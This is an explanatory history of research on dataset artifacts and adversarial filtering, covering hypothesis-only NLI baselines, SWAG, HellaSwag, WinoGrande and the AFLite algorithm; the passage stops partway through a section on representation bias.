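# Dataset artifacts and adversarial filtering: research at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington

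## 2018: Models answer test questions without reading them in full

Dataset artifacts are accidental patterns that give away the right answers to a collection of questions. A model that picks up such a pattern can score well on a test of reading or reasoning while doing little of either. One way to remove artifacts is adversarial filtering, in which researchers run a model on the questions and replace the wrong answers that it spots too easily. Much of the early work on finding and removing artifacts in language tests came from two Seattle institutions, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington.

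Ai2 is a non-profit research institute that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. The university's computer science school is named after him, and some researchers have worked at both institutions. Noah Smith does research at both, according to White (2026), in *Professors Katharina Reinecke, Noah A. Smith on transparent and beneficial AI*. Yejin Choi, a professor at the school in those years, also led a group at Ai2 that worked on common sense, and Roy Schwartz held posts at both. Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student of Choi's, built the tests SWAG and HellaSwag. Keisuke Sakaguchi and Ronan Le Bras, at Ai2, led the work on the WinoGrande test and on AFLite, a method for deleting questions that are too predictable. Swabha Swayamdipta began working with the group as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, then later joined Ai2 and led its work on charting training examples.

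The tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models. The makers of a benchmark usually divide it into a training set, from which a model learns, and a test set, which they hold back for scoring. Around 2018, researchers either trained a model from scratch on the training set or, increasingly, fine-tuned one, which meant taking a model that had already learned from a large body of general text and training it further on examples of the one task. The training and test questions came from the same source, so any habits of the people who wrote them appeared in both sets, and a model that learned those habits in training scored higher on the test as a result.

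The story cloze task was an early case. Its makers showed crowd workers (people paid to do small jobs online) the first four sentences of a story and asked them to write one coherent and one incoherent closing sentence. A model has to pick the coherent one. Nine simple baselines had scored at about chance, which suggested that the task required real understanding. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a linear classifier on the style of the endings alone, using their length and short sequences of words and characters. Without the story, it picked the right ending 72.4% of the time, 2.3 points below the best system then known. Each pair of endings came from one writer, so differences between writers cannot explain the result. When asked for an incoherent ending, people wrote slightly shorter sentences, with fewer pronouns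 and more negative words such as "hates".

### Clues in the hypotheses

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The two main datasets were the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), with about 570,000 pairs, and MultiNLI, with more than 425,000. SNLI took its premises from captions of Flickr photographs, while MultiNLI used more varied material, including fiction, letters and telephone speech. For both datasets, crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one that was definitely not true.

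In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested how well a program could do the task without the premise. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that represents a text by its words and two-word sequences and otherwise ignores word order. Given only the hypothesis, it labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most frequent label. On MultiNLI's "matched" test set, which covers the same genres as the training data, it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the most frequent label. Samuel Bowman, a co-author, had helped create both datasets. Researchers call a model that receives only part of each question a partial-input baseline.

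The explanation is how people write when they have to produce many sentences quickly. SNLI's instructions to workers included an example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors", which replaces the specific words with generic ones and drops the number. The neutral hypothesis had puppies running "to catch a stick", a purpose that the premise neither states nor excludes. The contradictory one put the pets on a couch. Workers seem to have followed the example, since *animal* and *outdoors* became strong signs of entailment across the corpus, and added purposes and causes became typical of neutral hypotheses. For contradictions, they often used plain negation, which the example does not contain. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that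 the phrase "nobody is" occurs in SNLI only in contradictions.

To find such words systematically, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label, or class:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / ( p(word) × p(class) ) ]

The numerator is the probability that the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they were independent. PMI is zero for a word that is spread evenly across the classes and rises as the word concentrates in one class. If contradictions make up a third of the data and nine in ten uses of a word fall in contradictions, the ratio inside the logarithm is 2.7. The researchers added 100 to every raw count to keep rare words from topping the list by chance. Even so, none of SNLI's top five words for contradiction appears in more than 3.2% of the contradictions in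 the training set, so the classifier's 67% must come from many small habits together.

The length of a hypothesis was also a clue to its label. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI had a median of nine words, because writers added details, while 60% of entailed hypotheses had seven or fewer. Some workers apparently wrote entailments by just deleting words from the premise. Of the entailed hypotheses, 8.8% used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

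Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into Easy examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and Hard examples, which it got wrong. They retrained three leading NLI models on the original training data and scored them on both parts. The best of them, the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN), scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the Easy part and 72.7% on the Hard part. On matched MultiNLI, its scores were 77.0%, 87.6% and 64.1%. The researchers concluded that the field had overestimated its progress and that NLI remained a hard open problem.

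The gap has since narrowed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, divided MultiNLI's development set in a similar way and tested current language models on it. OLMo 3 32B, an open model from Ai2 that they prompted without fine-tuning, scored 93.6% on the easy examples and 87.4% on the hard ones, a gap of about 6 points compared with more than 23 for DIIN.

Gururangan and colleagues had considered deleting the Easy examples, but gave two reasons for caution. First, deletion can create new artifacts. Removing every contradiction that contains the word "no", for example, leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it becomes a clue to those labels. Second, deletion can also remove things that a model ought to learn. A dog is an animal, and an example that depends on this fact is sound even if the word "animal" gives away the label. Because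 the fault lies in the mix of examples and not in any single one, they preferred to balance the clues across labels, though AFLite later used deletion.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University independently reached similar results in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). They trained a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten NLI datasets, and on six of them it did better than always guessing the most frequent label. SNLI showed the largest gain, from 34.3% to 69.0%. Crowd workers' habits cannot fully explain these results, because the six included datasets for which nobody had been asked to write hypotheses. On one of these, which a program had converted from annotations of the roles that words play in sentences, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, while the best published result for a model given the full input was 80.6%. Some newer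 tests can also be answered from partial input. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a classifier that reached 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from the answer choices alone.

### From a shortcut in the data to a shortcut in the model

A partial-input baseline is a separate model, so its performance on half of the question doesn't prove how another model uses all of it. Gururangan and colleagues nevertheless wrote that NLI models rely heavily on artifacts and that most of their success came from the Easy examples. Their figures give that claim only limited support. Easy examples made up 67% of SNLI's test set, so a model that found Easy and Hard examples equally difficult would still get about two thirds of its correct answers from the Easy ones. For DIIN, the share was about 72%. The hypothesis-only classifier also gets every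 Hard example wrong by definition, so a model that used only the same clues in the same way would score close to zero on those examples. DIIN scored 72.7% on them, so it must have relied heavily on the premise.

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) directly tested whether models ignore the premise. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a standard language model of the time, on SNLI, and picked test examples that either a hypothesis-only model or a simple bag-of-words model had labeled correctly. Then they rewrote each premise by hand so that the correct label changed, without changing the hypothesis. One premise described a little girl walking an ox through a lush green field, which contradicted the hypothesis that she was riding it in a desert. The new premise put her on the ox's back in the Sahara, which made the hypothesis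 true. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer as before and be wrong.

RoBERTa changed its answer to match the edit in 76 to 90% of cases for five of the six possible changes of label. For the change from neutral to entailment, it did so in only 42%, perhaps because a hypothesis full of added details looks neutral regardless of the premise. The average over all six was 73%. On another 300 edited examples, from a related task in which new information strengthens or weakens a conclusion, the rate was about 75%. Srikanth and Rudinger called partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs" because a high score shows that a model could be ignoring the context, but not whether it is.

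A later study by researchers from Ai2, the University of Washington and elsewhere, including Smith, found that whether models use the full input depends on the dataset. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced each premise with a random one from another example. The new premise is almost always unrelated to the hypothesis, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. Models fine-tuned on RTE, a smaller NLI dataset, did so at least 97% of the time, but models fine-tuned on MultiNLI did so only 47 to 82% of the time. A strong partial-input baseline was also a poor guide to what the full model did. On the reading comprehension dataset SQuAD 2.0, such baselines scored very high, yet the full models nearly always responded to the swap.

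The results of the two studies are closer than the title of the first suggests. Both tested the base version of RoBERTa. Elazar and colleagues measured its attentiveness at 73.4% on MultiNLI, almost exactly the average that Srikanth and Rudinger found on SNLI. The match is partly luck, because the datasets and tests differ, but in both studies the model usually took the premise into account and failed to in about a quarter of the cases the researchers chose. The failure was also easy to repair in another model, T5-large. When Elazar and colleagues added mismatched pairs labeled "neutral" to its training data, its attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%.

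A low partial-input score doesn't show that a dataset is free of artifacts either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with a modified version of SNLI. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and let the combination determine the label. For example, A with B meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction, and A with D meant neutral. Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so one code word alone doesn't reveal the label. But a model given both sentences can get every label from the two code words without understanding either sentence.

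Real data contain milder versions of the same thing. On the original SNLI, a hypothesis-only classifier built on the language model BERT scored 70.1%. When Feng and colleagues also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples it had previously failed. One of these paired the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" with the single word "camera". No person would call that a contradiction, but the classifier did, because it had learned that children in captions tend to smile at cameras. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) points to overlap in wording between premise and hypothesis as another such clue, since a baseline that measures only this overlap did relatively well on SNLI's Hard examples.

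Dataset makers still draw the inference that Feng and colleagues warned against. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test of knowledge about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21 to 29%, below the one in three expected from guessing, and concludes that a model must reason over both sentences. Such scores rule out, at most, simple clues in the hypothesis.

### Hypotheses written by language models

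Language models are cheaper than crowd workers, and many researchers now use them to write datasets. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's workers had received and had them write hypotheses for a third of the premises in its training set. When the researchers checked 300 of GPT-4's examples individually, they agreed with 94% of the labels, slightly more than for SNLI itself. But a classifier given only the hypotheses scored 96% on GPT-4's, 91% on Llama 2's and 86% on Mistral 7B's, compared with 72% on the human ones. GPT-4 had used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions.

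GPT-4's hypotheses seem to have contained much the same patterns as people's, but more consistently. A classifier trained on human-written hypotheses was more accurate on GPT-4's (88%) than on other human-written ones (72%). *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), a longer version of the study, found that ten words were enough to correctly label more than 60% of the hypotheses from any of the three models. A classifier using ten words from the human data was barely more accurate than always guessing the most frequent label.

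Newer models can leave the same traces. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick write hypotheses for sentences from Wikipedia that were less than three months old. When the prompt contained MultiNLI's instructions and some of its examples, a classifier trained only on MultiNLI's hypotheses labeled 65.5% of the new ones correctly, compared with 54.3% on MultiNLI itself. When the prompt ruled out the best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions, its accuracy fell to 41.9%. The samples were small (168 and 148 items), and the first prompt more or less encouraged imitation, but the drop suggests that clear instructions can prevent much of the problem when the hypotheses are written.

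The same items show that current models can draw the inference without the clues but still respond to them. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all nouns, each of the eight models they tested kept more of its above-chance performance on the MultiNLI-style items (50 to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37 to 57%). When the researchers left only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not", all seven models tested this way kept more on the cue-free items. With the sentences intact, all eight models scored between 93 and 98% on the cue-free items.

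## 2018 to 2019: SWAG, HellaSwag and adversarial filtering

When people write thousands of wrong answers, they leave clues that the answers are wrong. Wrong answers written by a program also contain patterns that a model can learn to recognize. To address this, *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) proposed adversarial filtering (AF), which generates far more wrong answers than a test needs and keeps those that a model has trouble telling from real ones.

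They used AF to build a test of common sense, also called SWAG. Each question gives a caption from a video and the first words of the next caption, and a model has to choose the most likely of four endings. The right ending comes from the real next caption, so nobody had to invent it for the test. The captions came from YouTube clips of everyday activities and from films. One question begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She". In the right ending she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", while in one of the wrong ones she sits on a bench as her sister plays with a doll.

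### How adversarial filtering works

AF uses two kinds of model. A generator writes candidate wrong endings, and a discriminator tries to tell them from the real one. SWAG's generator was an LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes text one word at a time. The researchers trained it on books and then on video captions, and had it write 1,023 different endings for each context. AF keeps nine of these at a time and improves the selection over many rounds:

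1. Split the contexts at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train the discriminator on the 80% to score real endings above generated ones.
3. Score the endings of the other 20%. A generated ending is "easy" if it scores below the real ending for the same context.
4. In each of these contexts, replace two easy endings with unused ones that score higher than those they replace.

Take an invented context, "A man fills a kettle. He", with three of its nine generated endings and two from the unused pool:

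| Ending | Discriminator's score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| puts it on the stove (real) | 0.80 | stays |
| waves to the camera | 0.85 | stays, since it outscores the real ending |
| drinks the stove | 0.45 | goes out |
| water the of kettle | 0.10 | goes out |
| pours it over his hat | 0.90 | comes in |
| folds it into a towel | 0.60 | comes in |

The towel ending still scores below the real one, but it is harder than the ending it replaced, and a later round may replace it too. Because the split changes every round, the discriminator always scores contexts it hasn't just trained on, and it eventually scores every context. The aim is a set of questions that stays hard however one divides it into training and test data.

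For SWAG, the discriminator combined four simple models. One used an ending's length and how predictable its wording was, and the others used its individual words, its short word sequences, and its pattern of common words and parts of speech. The researchers chose these stylistic features because style shouldn't determine what happens next in a video. Over the rounds of filtering, the discriminator's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance.

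Crowd workers then viewed the real ending mixed with five generated ones, picked the best and second best, and marked any gibberish. The real ending came first or second 73.7% of the time. In those cases, the researchers kept it as the right answer and discarded generated endings that a worker had rated best or marked as gibberish. When a worker preferred a generated ending to the real one, the researchers also added a training question with the generated ending as the right answer. More than 25,000 of SWAG's 113,000 questions are of this kind. The whole dataset cost $23,000, or about 20 cents a question.

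Five workers, by vote, answered 88% of a sample of SWAG questions correctly. The best model, an NLI system that used word representations from Ai2's language model ELMo, scored 59.2%. The simple classifier fastText, which had correctly labeled 67% of SNLI from the hypotheses alone, scored only 29% on SWAG, where guessing would score 25%. So AF had removed the simplest clues. But a stronger model, also built on ELMo, scored about 43% from the endings alone, and Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle artifacts probably remained.

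### Why BERT did so well on SWAG

Within months BERT, a Google language model trained on Wikipedia and books, scored over 86% on SWAG. The New York Times ran an article headlined "Finally, a machine that can finish your sentence." To investigate what BERT had learned, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, trained and tested it on altered versions of SWAG. It scored 86.7% on the normal questions and 74.8% when given only the endings. When they kept the context but shuffled the words within each ending, its accuracy fell by less than 10 points. With no context and shuffled endings, it still scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best earlier model had scored on the normal questions.

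A jumbled ending without its context gives almost no information about what would plausibly happen next, so most of that 60.4% must come from differences in vocabulary between human and machine text. As with hypothesis-only baselines in NLI, however, this doesn't show how much BERT relied on such clues when it could also read the context. BERT also needed more than 16,000 training examples to approach human accuracy, though it passed the older model's 59% after only 64. Zellers and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had mainly taught it patterns specific to the dataset.

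They then traced the problem to the generator by running AF again with BERT-Large, the larger version of BERT, as the discriminator. BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75% on endings from SWAG's old generator, but it fell below 30% on endings from OpenAI's first GPT model. AF can only select from the endings the generator produces, so it fails when the discriminator can detect signs of machine generation in nearly all of them. In the original filtering, accuracy had fallen to chance only because the discriminator was too weak to detect those signs.

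### HellaSwag

HellaSwag, the replacement for SWAG, used GPT as the generator and BERT-Large as the discriminator. Zellers and colleagues kept the YouTube captions, dropped the film captions and added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles.

Longer endings were easier for BERT and much easier for people. AF brought BERT's accuracy down to about 35%, 40% and 50% on WikiHow endings of one, two and three sentences. Before any human checks, people chose correctly 93.5% of the time on two-sentence WikiHow endings, which averaged 41 tokens (words or pieces of words), and only 60% of the time on captions, which averaged 13. BERT scored 41.1% on the WikiHow endings and 25.5% on the captions. A longer ending gives the generator more chances to write nonsense, which people detected far more often than BERT did. Zellers and colleagues settled on two sentences, a length they called a "Goldilocks"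 zone.

Several rounds of human checks raised people's accuracy on the captions to 94%. In each round, the researchers kept the three wrong endings that workers liked least and replaced the others. This partly undid the filtering, because endings that look worse to people are often easier for a model to rule out too. On the final test set, BERT scored 51.7% on the captions, about twice its accuracy before the checks.

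The finished HellaSwag dataset had 70,000 questions. People scored 95.6% and BERT-Large scored 47.3%. No other model passed 42%. BERT scored about 5 points lower on activities and topics missing from its training data than on familiar ones.

In a transfer test, a BERT-Large trained on SWAG scored 34.6% on HellaSwag, about 12 points lower than one trained on HellaSwag. On the WikiHow questions it scored 28%, close to chance. Zellers and colleagues took this as a sign that solving SWAG had hardly required general common sense. The result does show that little of what BERT learned on SWAG carried over, but HellaSwag was hard for BERT by design, since the team had chosen wrong endings that BERT tended to mistake for real ones. Models trained on HellaSwag reached 69% on SWAG's film captions, a kind of text they had not trained on.

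Zellers and colleagues also tested how difficult the questions would be for a stronger model than the one used to filter them. They filtered the WikiHow questions with BERT-Base, which has a third of BERT-Large's parameters, and BERT-Large then scored 63% on them. They stressed that this was still far from solving the task. But BERT-Large had scored only about 41% on WikiHow questions filtered using BERT-Large itself, so a large part of HellaSwag's difficulty depended on which model did the filtering.

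### The forecast and the proposal for evolving benchmarks

To estimate how long HellaSwag would remain difficult for models, Zellers and colleagues plotted the accuracy of existing models against their pretraining time and extrapolated the trend. They projected that, unless algorithms improved, reaching human-level accuracy would take a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years, on a single fast graphics card of the time.

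Progress was much faster than forecast. In July 2019, two months after the first results, RoBERTa scored 85.2% on Zellers and colleagues' leaderboard. RoBERTa was largely BERT trained for longer on more data, so BERT had been a poor guide to what extra training could achieve. In October 2022, Zhang, Wang and colleagues passed the human score in *Task Compass*, with 95.94% on the test set. They combined three models of 567 million parameters each and ran their experiments on eight graphics processors. They started from DeBERTa-V3-Large, which someone else had already pretrained, so the eight processors don't account for all the computation. Fine-tuning on HellaSwag alone gave 95.1% on the validation set, the public questions that most researchers use for testing. The forecast had allowed for better algorithms, and DeBERTa did use a different pretraining method, but the forecast was still badly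 wrong about how long the test would stay hard.

GPT-4 reached 95.3% on HellaSwag in March 2023, given ten example questions. Later that year, *Gemini* (2023) described an experiment in which a hundred extra training steps on web extracts matching HellaSwag's training set brought Gemini Ultra to 96.0% with one example question. Its official score, for which Google had removed such text, was 87.8% with ten. Because the number of examples differed, the gap can't be attributed to the extra training alone, but Google concluded that HellaSwag results are sensitive to what goes into pretraining.

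Zellers and colleagues had expected models to solve HellaSwag eventually and proposed that benchmarks should evolve with them. Each time models solved a version, researchers would build another in the same format, using the best generator and discriminator then available. They argued that the task itself could be called solved only when this process no longer produced a hard dataset.

Researchers have kept replacing benchmarks, mostly with harder tasks rather than refiltered versions of old ones. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) estimates that GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, usefully distinguished between models for about two years, and that MMLU, an exam-style test, did so for about four. MMLU's successors include tests with harder knowledge questions, and developers increasingly compare models on long programming tasks.

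Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HellaSwag-Pro*, followed the original method more closely when they built a Chinese HellaSwag of 12,000 questions. A language model wrote the wrong answers for their first version, but these were too easy to rule out. They had a model rewrite them, kept the rewrites that misled several other models, and had people remove those that were too hard for humans. They replaced 2,451 items in total.

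The human step shows the main weakness of the proposal. AF needs a generator that writes endings people recognize as wrong, but a better generator writes more endings that are reasonable. Zellers and colleagues recognized this dependence and tied the future of such tests to progress in text generation. As generators improve, the people who check their output have to do more of the work, and eventually a failure to build a hard version could mean only that the generator no longer makes useful mistakes.

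### What the audits found

Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, examined all 10,042 validation questions. They gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash a list of possible faults and told it which answer was supposed to be right. Two sets of human annotations on a sample agreed with the model about as well as with each other. An earlier review of 300 questions by Edwin Chen had found errors in 36%, but the new audit looked for more kinds of fault and found more. Since GPT wrote only the wrong endings, faults in the prompts and right answers must come from the captions and articles:

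| Fault | Captions | WikiHow | All questions | Main origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors or typos in the prompt | 46.1% | 23.6% | 30.9% | source text |
| Grammar errors or typos in the right answer | 17.3% | 27.3% | 24.1% | source text |
| Right answer illogical | 4.2% | 2.7% | 3.2% | source text |
| Grammar errors or typos in wrong answers | 54.6% | 75.2% | 68.6% | generator |
| Implausible wrong answers | 67.8% | 93.3% | 85.1% | generator and human checks |
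| More than one correct answer | 11.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% | AF |

The questions with several correct answers result most directly from AF itself. It selects endings that a model rates highly, but some of those are simply good endings, and the human checks missed some of them. The implausible endings, such as one recommending car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl", arose differently. AF tends to remove nonsense that its discriminator can detect, so what remained was largely nonsense that BERT couldn't detect in 2019. The human checks then favored the endings that people found least convincing. This was partly intended, because the test needed wrong endings that people would reject easily. But Chizhov and colleagues argue that a wrong ending should be wrong because of the context, and many of these look wrong on their own. A newer model that recognizes the nonsense can use it to rule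 out wrong endings, much as BERT had used the LSTM's style.

To measure the effect, they removed the prompts and tested ten models on the endings alone. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same, and for 18% of the questions, all ten models chose the right ending without the prompt. Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the prompt plays no decisive role in about 68% of cases. That goes too far, because a model that uses the prompt will also pick the right ending when it can be guessed without the prompt. The unchanged choices also include wrong ones. Accuracy is a clearer measure. When Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba, was given all four endings together, it scored about 92% with the prompt and 70% without it. Ai2's OLMo 2 32B fell from about 86% to 50%. Both models clearly used the prompt, but without it they still scored far above the 25% expected from guessing.

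Length was another clue, since generated endings were often shorter than real ones. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, scored 72% when the right answer was the longest and 59% when it wasn't. The usual scoring method picks the ending with the highest average probability per word, which favors longer endings because words become easier to predict as a text goes on.

Li and colleagues instead tested whether models could handle the same knowledge in another form. They turned 1,600 questions from the English and Chinese versions into 11,200 new ones, for example by rephrasing the story, asking what led to the ending, or adding a "not". On the English questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.6% on the originals to 70.2% on the new versions, while people stayed at about 96%. All 41 models tested lost accuracy overall. Simple rephrasing had little effect on accuracy, but the models averaged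 only 9% on the negated questions, well below chance.

The questions themselves may explain some of that failure. In Li and colleagues' example, a woman grips a barbell and "will not" do one of four things. The right answer, "swings and lands in her arms", is ungrammatical after "will not", but two of the wrong answers are grammatical. Li and colleagues scored the open models by the probability each model assigned to each ending, which penalizes bad grammar. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones did well on Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's cue-free NLI questions.

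### HellaSwag in 2026

Zellers and colleagues closed their leaderboard in November 2024, but developers still use HellaSwag, mainly to test models not yet trained to follow instructions. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) includes it among 14 widely used benchmarks. It can still separate small models, and *HobbyLM* (2026) reports 43.7% for a model with a billion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from one of China's leading AI companies, reports 88.0% for the base version of its largest model and 86.4% for that model's predecessor. Neither of these models saw any example questions first, so their scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's 95.3%.

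The highest score in LLM Reference's *HellaSwag* ranking is 99.1%, from an October 2026 run by the internet company Cloudflare that presented each question as multiple choice. If 8% of the questions have more than one correct answer, a model that judged only plausibility would often have to guess among the correct answers and might lose around 4 points. A score of 99.1% suggests that the model could also tell which ending came from the original text, unless the official answer was usually slightly better than the other correct ones.

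## 2019 to 2020: WinoGrande and the AFLite algorithm

Adversarial filtering replaces wrong answers, so it works only on tests whose wrong answers a program can write. It does not work on NLI, for example, because the three possible answers are always the same. In *WINOGRANDE*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", which also works on tests with fixed answers. It deletes a question when simple classifiers predict its answer too reliably. The researchers used AFLite to build WinoGrande, a test of common sense in which a model fills a gap in a sentence with one of two nouns or names.

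### Winograd schemas

WinoGrande is modeled on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010 to replace the Turing test. Each Winograd schema consists of two sentences that share an ambiguous pronoun and differ in only one or two words. One of Levesque's first examples was "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", where "it" means the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. The schemas are named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained a similar pair about city councilmen and demonstrators.

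The twin sentences protect the test against some shortcuts. A program that always chose the noun nearest to the pronoun would get one twin right and the other wrong, and score 50%, the same as guessing. This holds for any clue that doesn't involve the changed word. Levesque also excluded pairs that a program could solve by knowing which words often occur together (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, 2022). A sentence about whether a racecar or a school bus was going "fast" would break this rule, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear in the same text.

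Programs made little progress on the Winograd Schema Challenge for several years. In 2016, the best entrant in the challenge's only competition scored 58% on a set of similar pronoun problems. By mid-2019, language models scored around 90% on a variant of the challenge, but Sakaguchi and colleagues doubted that the models had acquired common sense so quickly.

One reason for doubt was that the original 273 problems, though written by experts, contained word associations that Levesque had tried to exclude. An earlier study had found them in 37 problems, or 13.5%. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees. Models often did much better on these problems than on the rest, according to *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues,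 2020). But a model that solved all 37 by association and guessed the others would score only about 57%. If shortcuts explained the scores near 90%, most of those shortcuts must have gone unnoticed.

### Building WinoGrande

Sakaguchi and colleagues paid crowd workers 40 cents for each pair of twin sentences. They required each pair to contain a word from a randomly chosen WikiHow article, to keep workers from reusing the same ideas. The twins had to share at least 70% of their words, and a blank replaced the pronoun.

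The workers wrote 77,000 problems, and three other workers checked each one. A problem passed if most of the three answered it correctly, one option was clearly better, and the words around the gap weren't enough to reveal the answer. Of the 53,000 that passed, the researchers used 6,000 to fine-tune RoBERTa, the language model that supplied AFLite's embeddings, and then discarded them. AFLite reduced the other 47,000 to 12,282, which the researchers divided into 9,248 for training, 1,267 for development and 1,767 for testing. They also made a larger training set of 40,938 by adding about 31,700 of the deleted problems to the 9,248.

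### How AFLite works

An embedding is the list of numbers by which a neural network represents a text. AFLite starts by having the fine-tuned RoBERTa compute an embedding for every problem, and it stores the results. It then works in rounds:

1. Draw 10,000 problems at random and train a linear classifier to predict the right option from their embeddings. A linear classifier only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.
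2. Have the classifier predict the answers to all the problems it didn't train on.
3. Do this 64 times, with a new random draw each time.
4. Give each problem a score, the share of correct predictions among the runs that held it out of training.
5. Delete the 500 problems with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer than 500 score at least 0.75.
6. Start another round, unless the last one deleted fewer than 500 problems or no more than 10,000 remain.

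In the first round, each run trains on 10,000 of the 47,000 problems and holds out the other 37,000. Each problem is therefore held out in about 50 of the 64 runs (64 × 37/47). If the classifiers get it right in 40 of those 50, its score is 0.80 and it becomes a candidate for removal. It stays for another round if 500 other problems score higher.

The scores become less reliable as the dataset shrinks. With about 12,300 problems left, a run that trains on 10,000 holds out only 2,300. Each problem therefore gets about 12 predictions per round, and nine correct predictions are enough to reach the threshold.

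Deleting nearly 35,000 problems at 500 per round takes about 70 rounds and 4,500 linear classifiers. This still takes much less compute than retraining a model like BERT in every round, as AF did for HellaSwag, because linear classifiers train quickly on stored embeddings.

### What AFLite detected

Many of the deleted problems shared a pattern of sentiment. In one pair, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one sentence and dull in the other. A model can solve both by matching words of the same sentiment, linking "exciting" to the toy the monkey loved and "dull" to the one he ignored. Counting words doesn't reveal this pattern because it depends on how two parts of the sentence relate, and neither "exciting" nor "dull" alone indicates a particular option.

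To compare AFLite with a filter based on word statistics, Sakaguchi and colleagues reduced each embedding to a single number. They then measured how much the distribution of this number differed between problems whose answer was the first option and those whose answer was the second. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 2.53 before filtering and 2.42 after they removed pairs using PMI, the word statistic that Gururangan and colleagues had applied to NLI. After AFLite, it was 0.12.

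The large drop was to be expected, since it was measured on the same embeddings that AFLite had used to choose which examples to delete. The drop also doesn't show whether the pattern was an artifact. It is reasonable common sense that someone who loves a toy probably finds it exciting, even if a model can reach the answer in a cruder way.

### Results on WinoGrande

After fine-tuning on the larger training set, RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the test set and BERT scored 64.9%. Human accuracy, based on the majority vote of three workers, was 94.0%. When the models received only the part of the sentence starting two words before the gap, RoBERTa scored 50.0% and BERT 51.9%, so word associations near the gap barely helped.

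In a footnote, Sakaguchi and colleagues report that both models performed at chance when trained only on the 9,248 filtered problems. RoBERTa reached 74.7% with 10,234 problems from the larger training set, so the small number of examples can't be the reason. AFLite is designed to have roughly this effect, since it repeatedly deletes problems whose answers a classifier trained on the others can predict. But the result also means that RoBERTa learned something from the deleted problems that helped it solve the ones AFLite kept.

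Training on WinoGrande also improved scores on older tests. RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande scored 90.1% on the original Winograd problems, none of which it had trained on, compared with 83.1% after training on an earlier set of similar problems that students had written. Sakaguchi and colleagues warned that such gains could reflect common sense or artifacts that the datasets shared, and left it to later research to distinguish the two.

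### The ideal filter

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, gave AFLite a theoretical basis. They defined the representation bias of a dataset S as the accuracy one can expect from a classifier that trains on the embeddings of one part of S and predicts the labels of the rest, T:

R(S) = average over random choices of T [ accuracy on T after training on the rest of S ]

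The value depends on the embeddings and the type of classifier. If linear classifiers do well, a simple rule applied to the embeddings can predict most labels.

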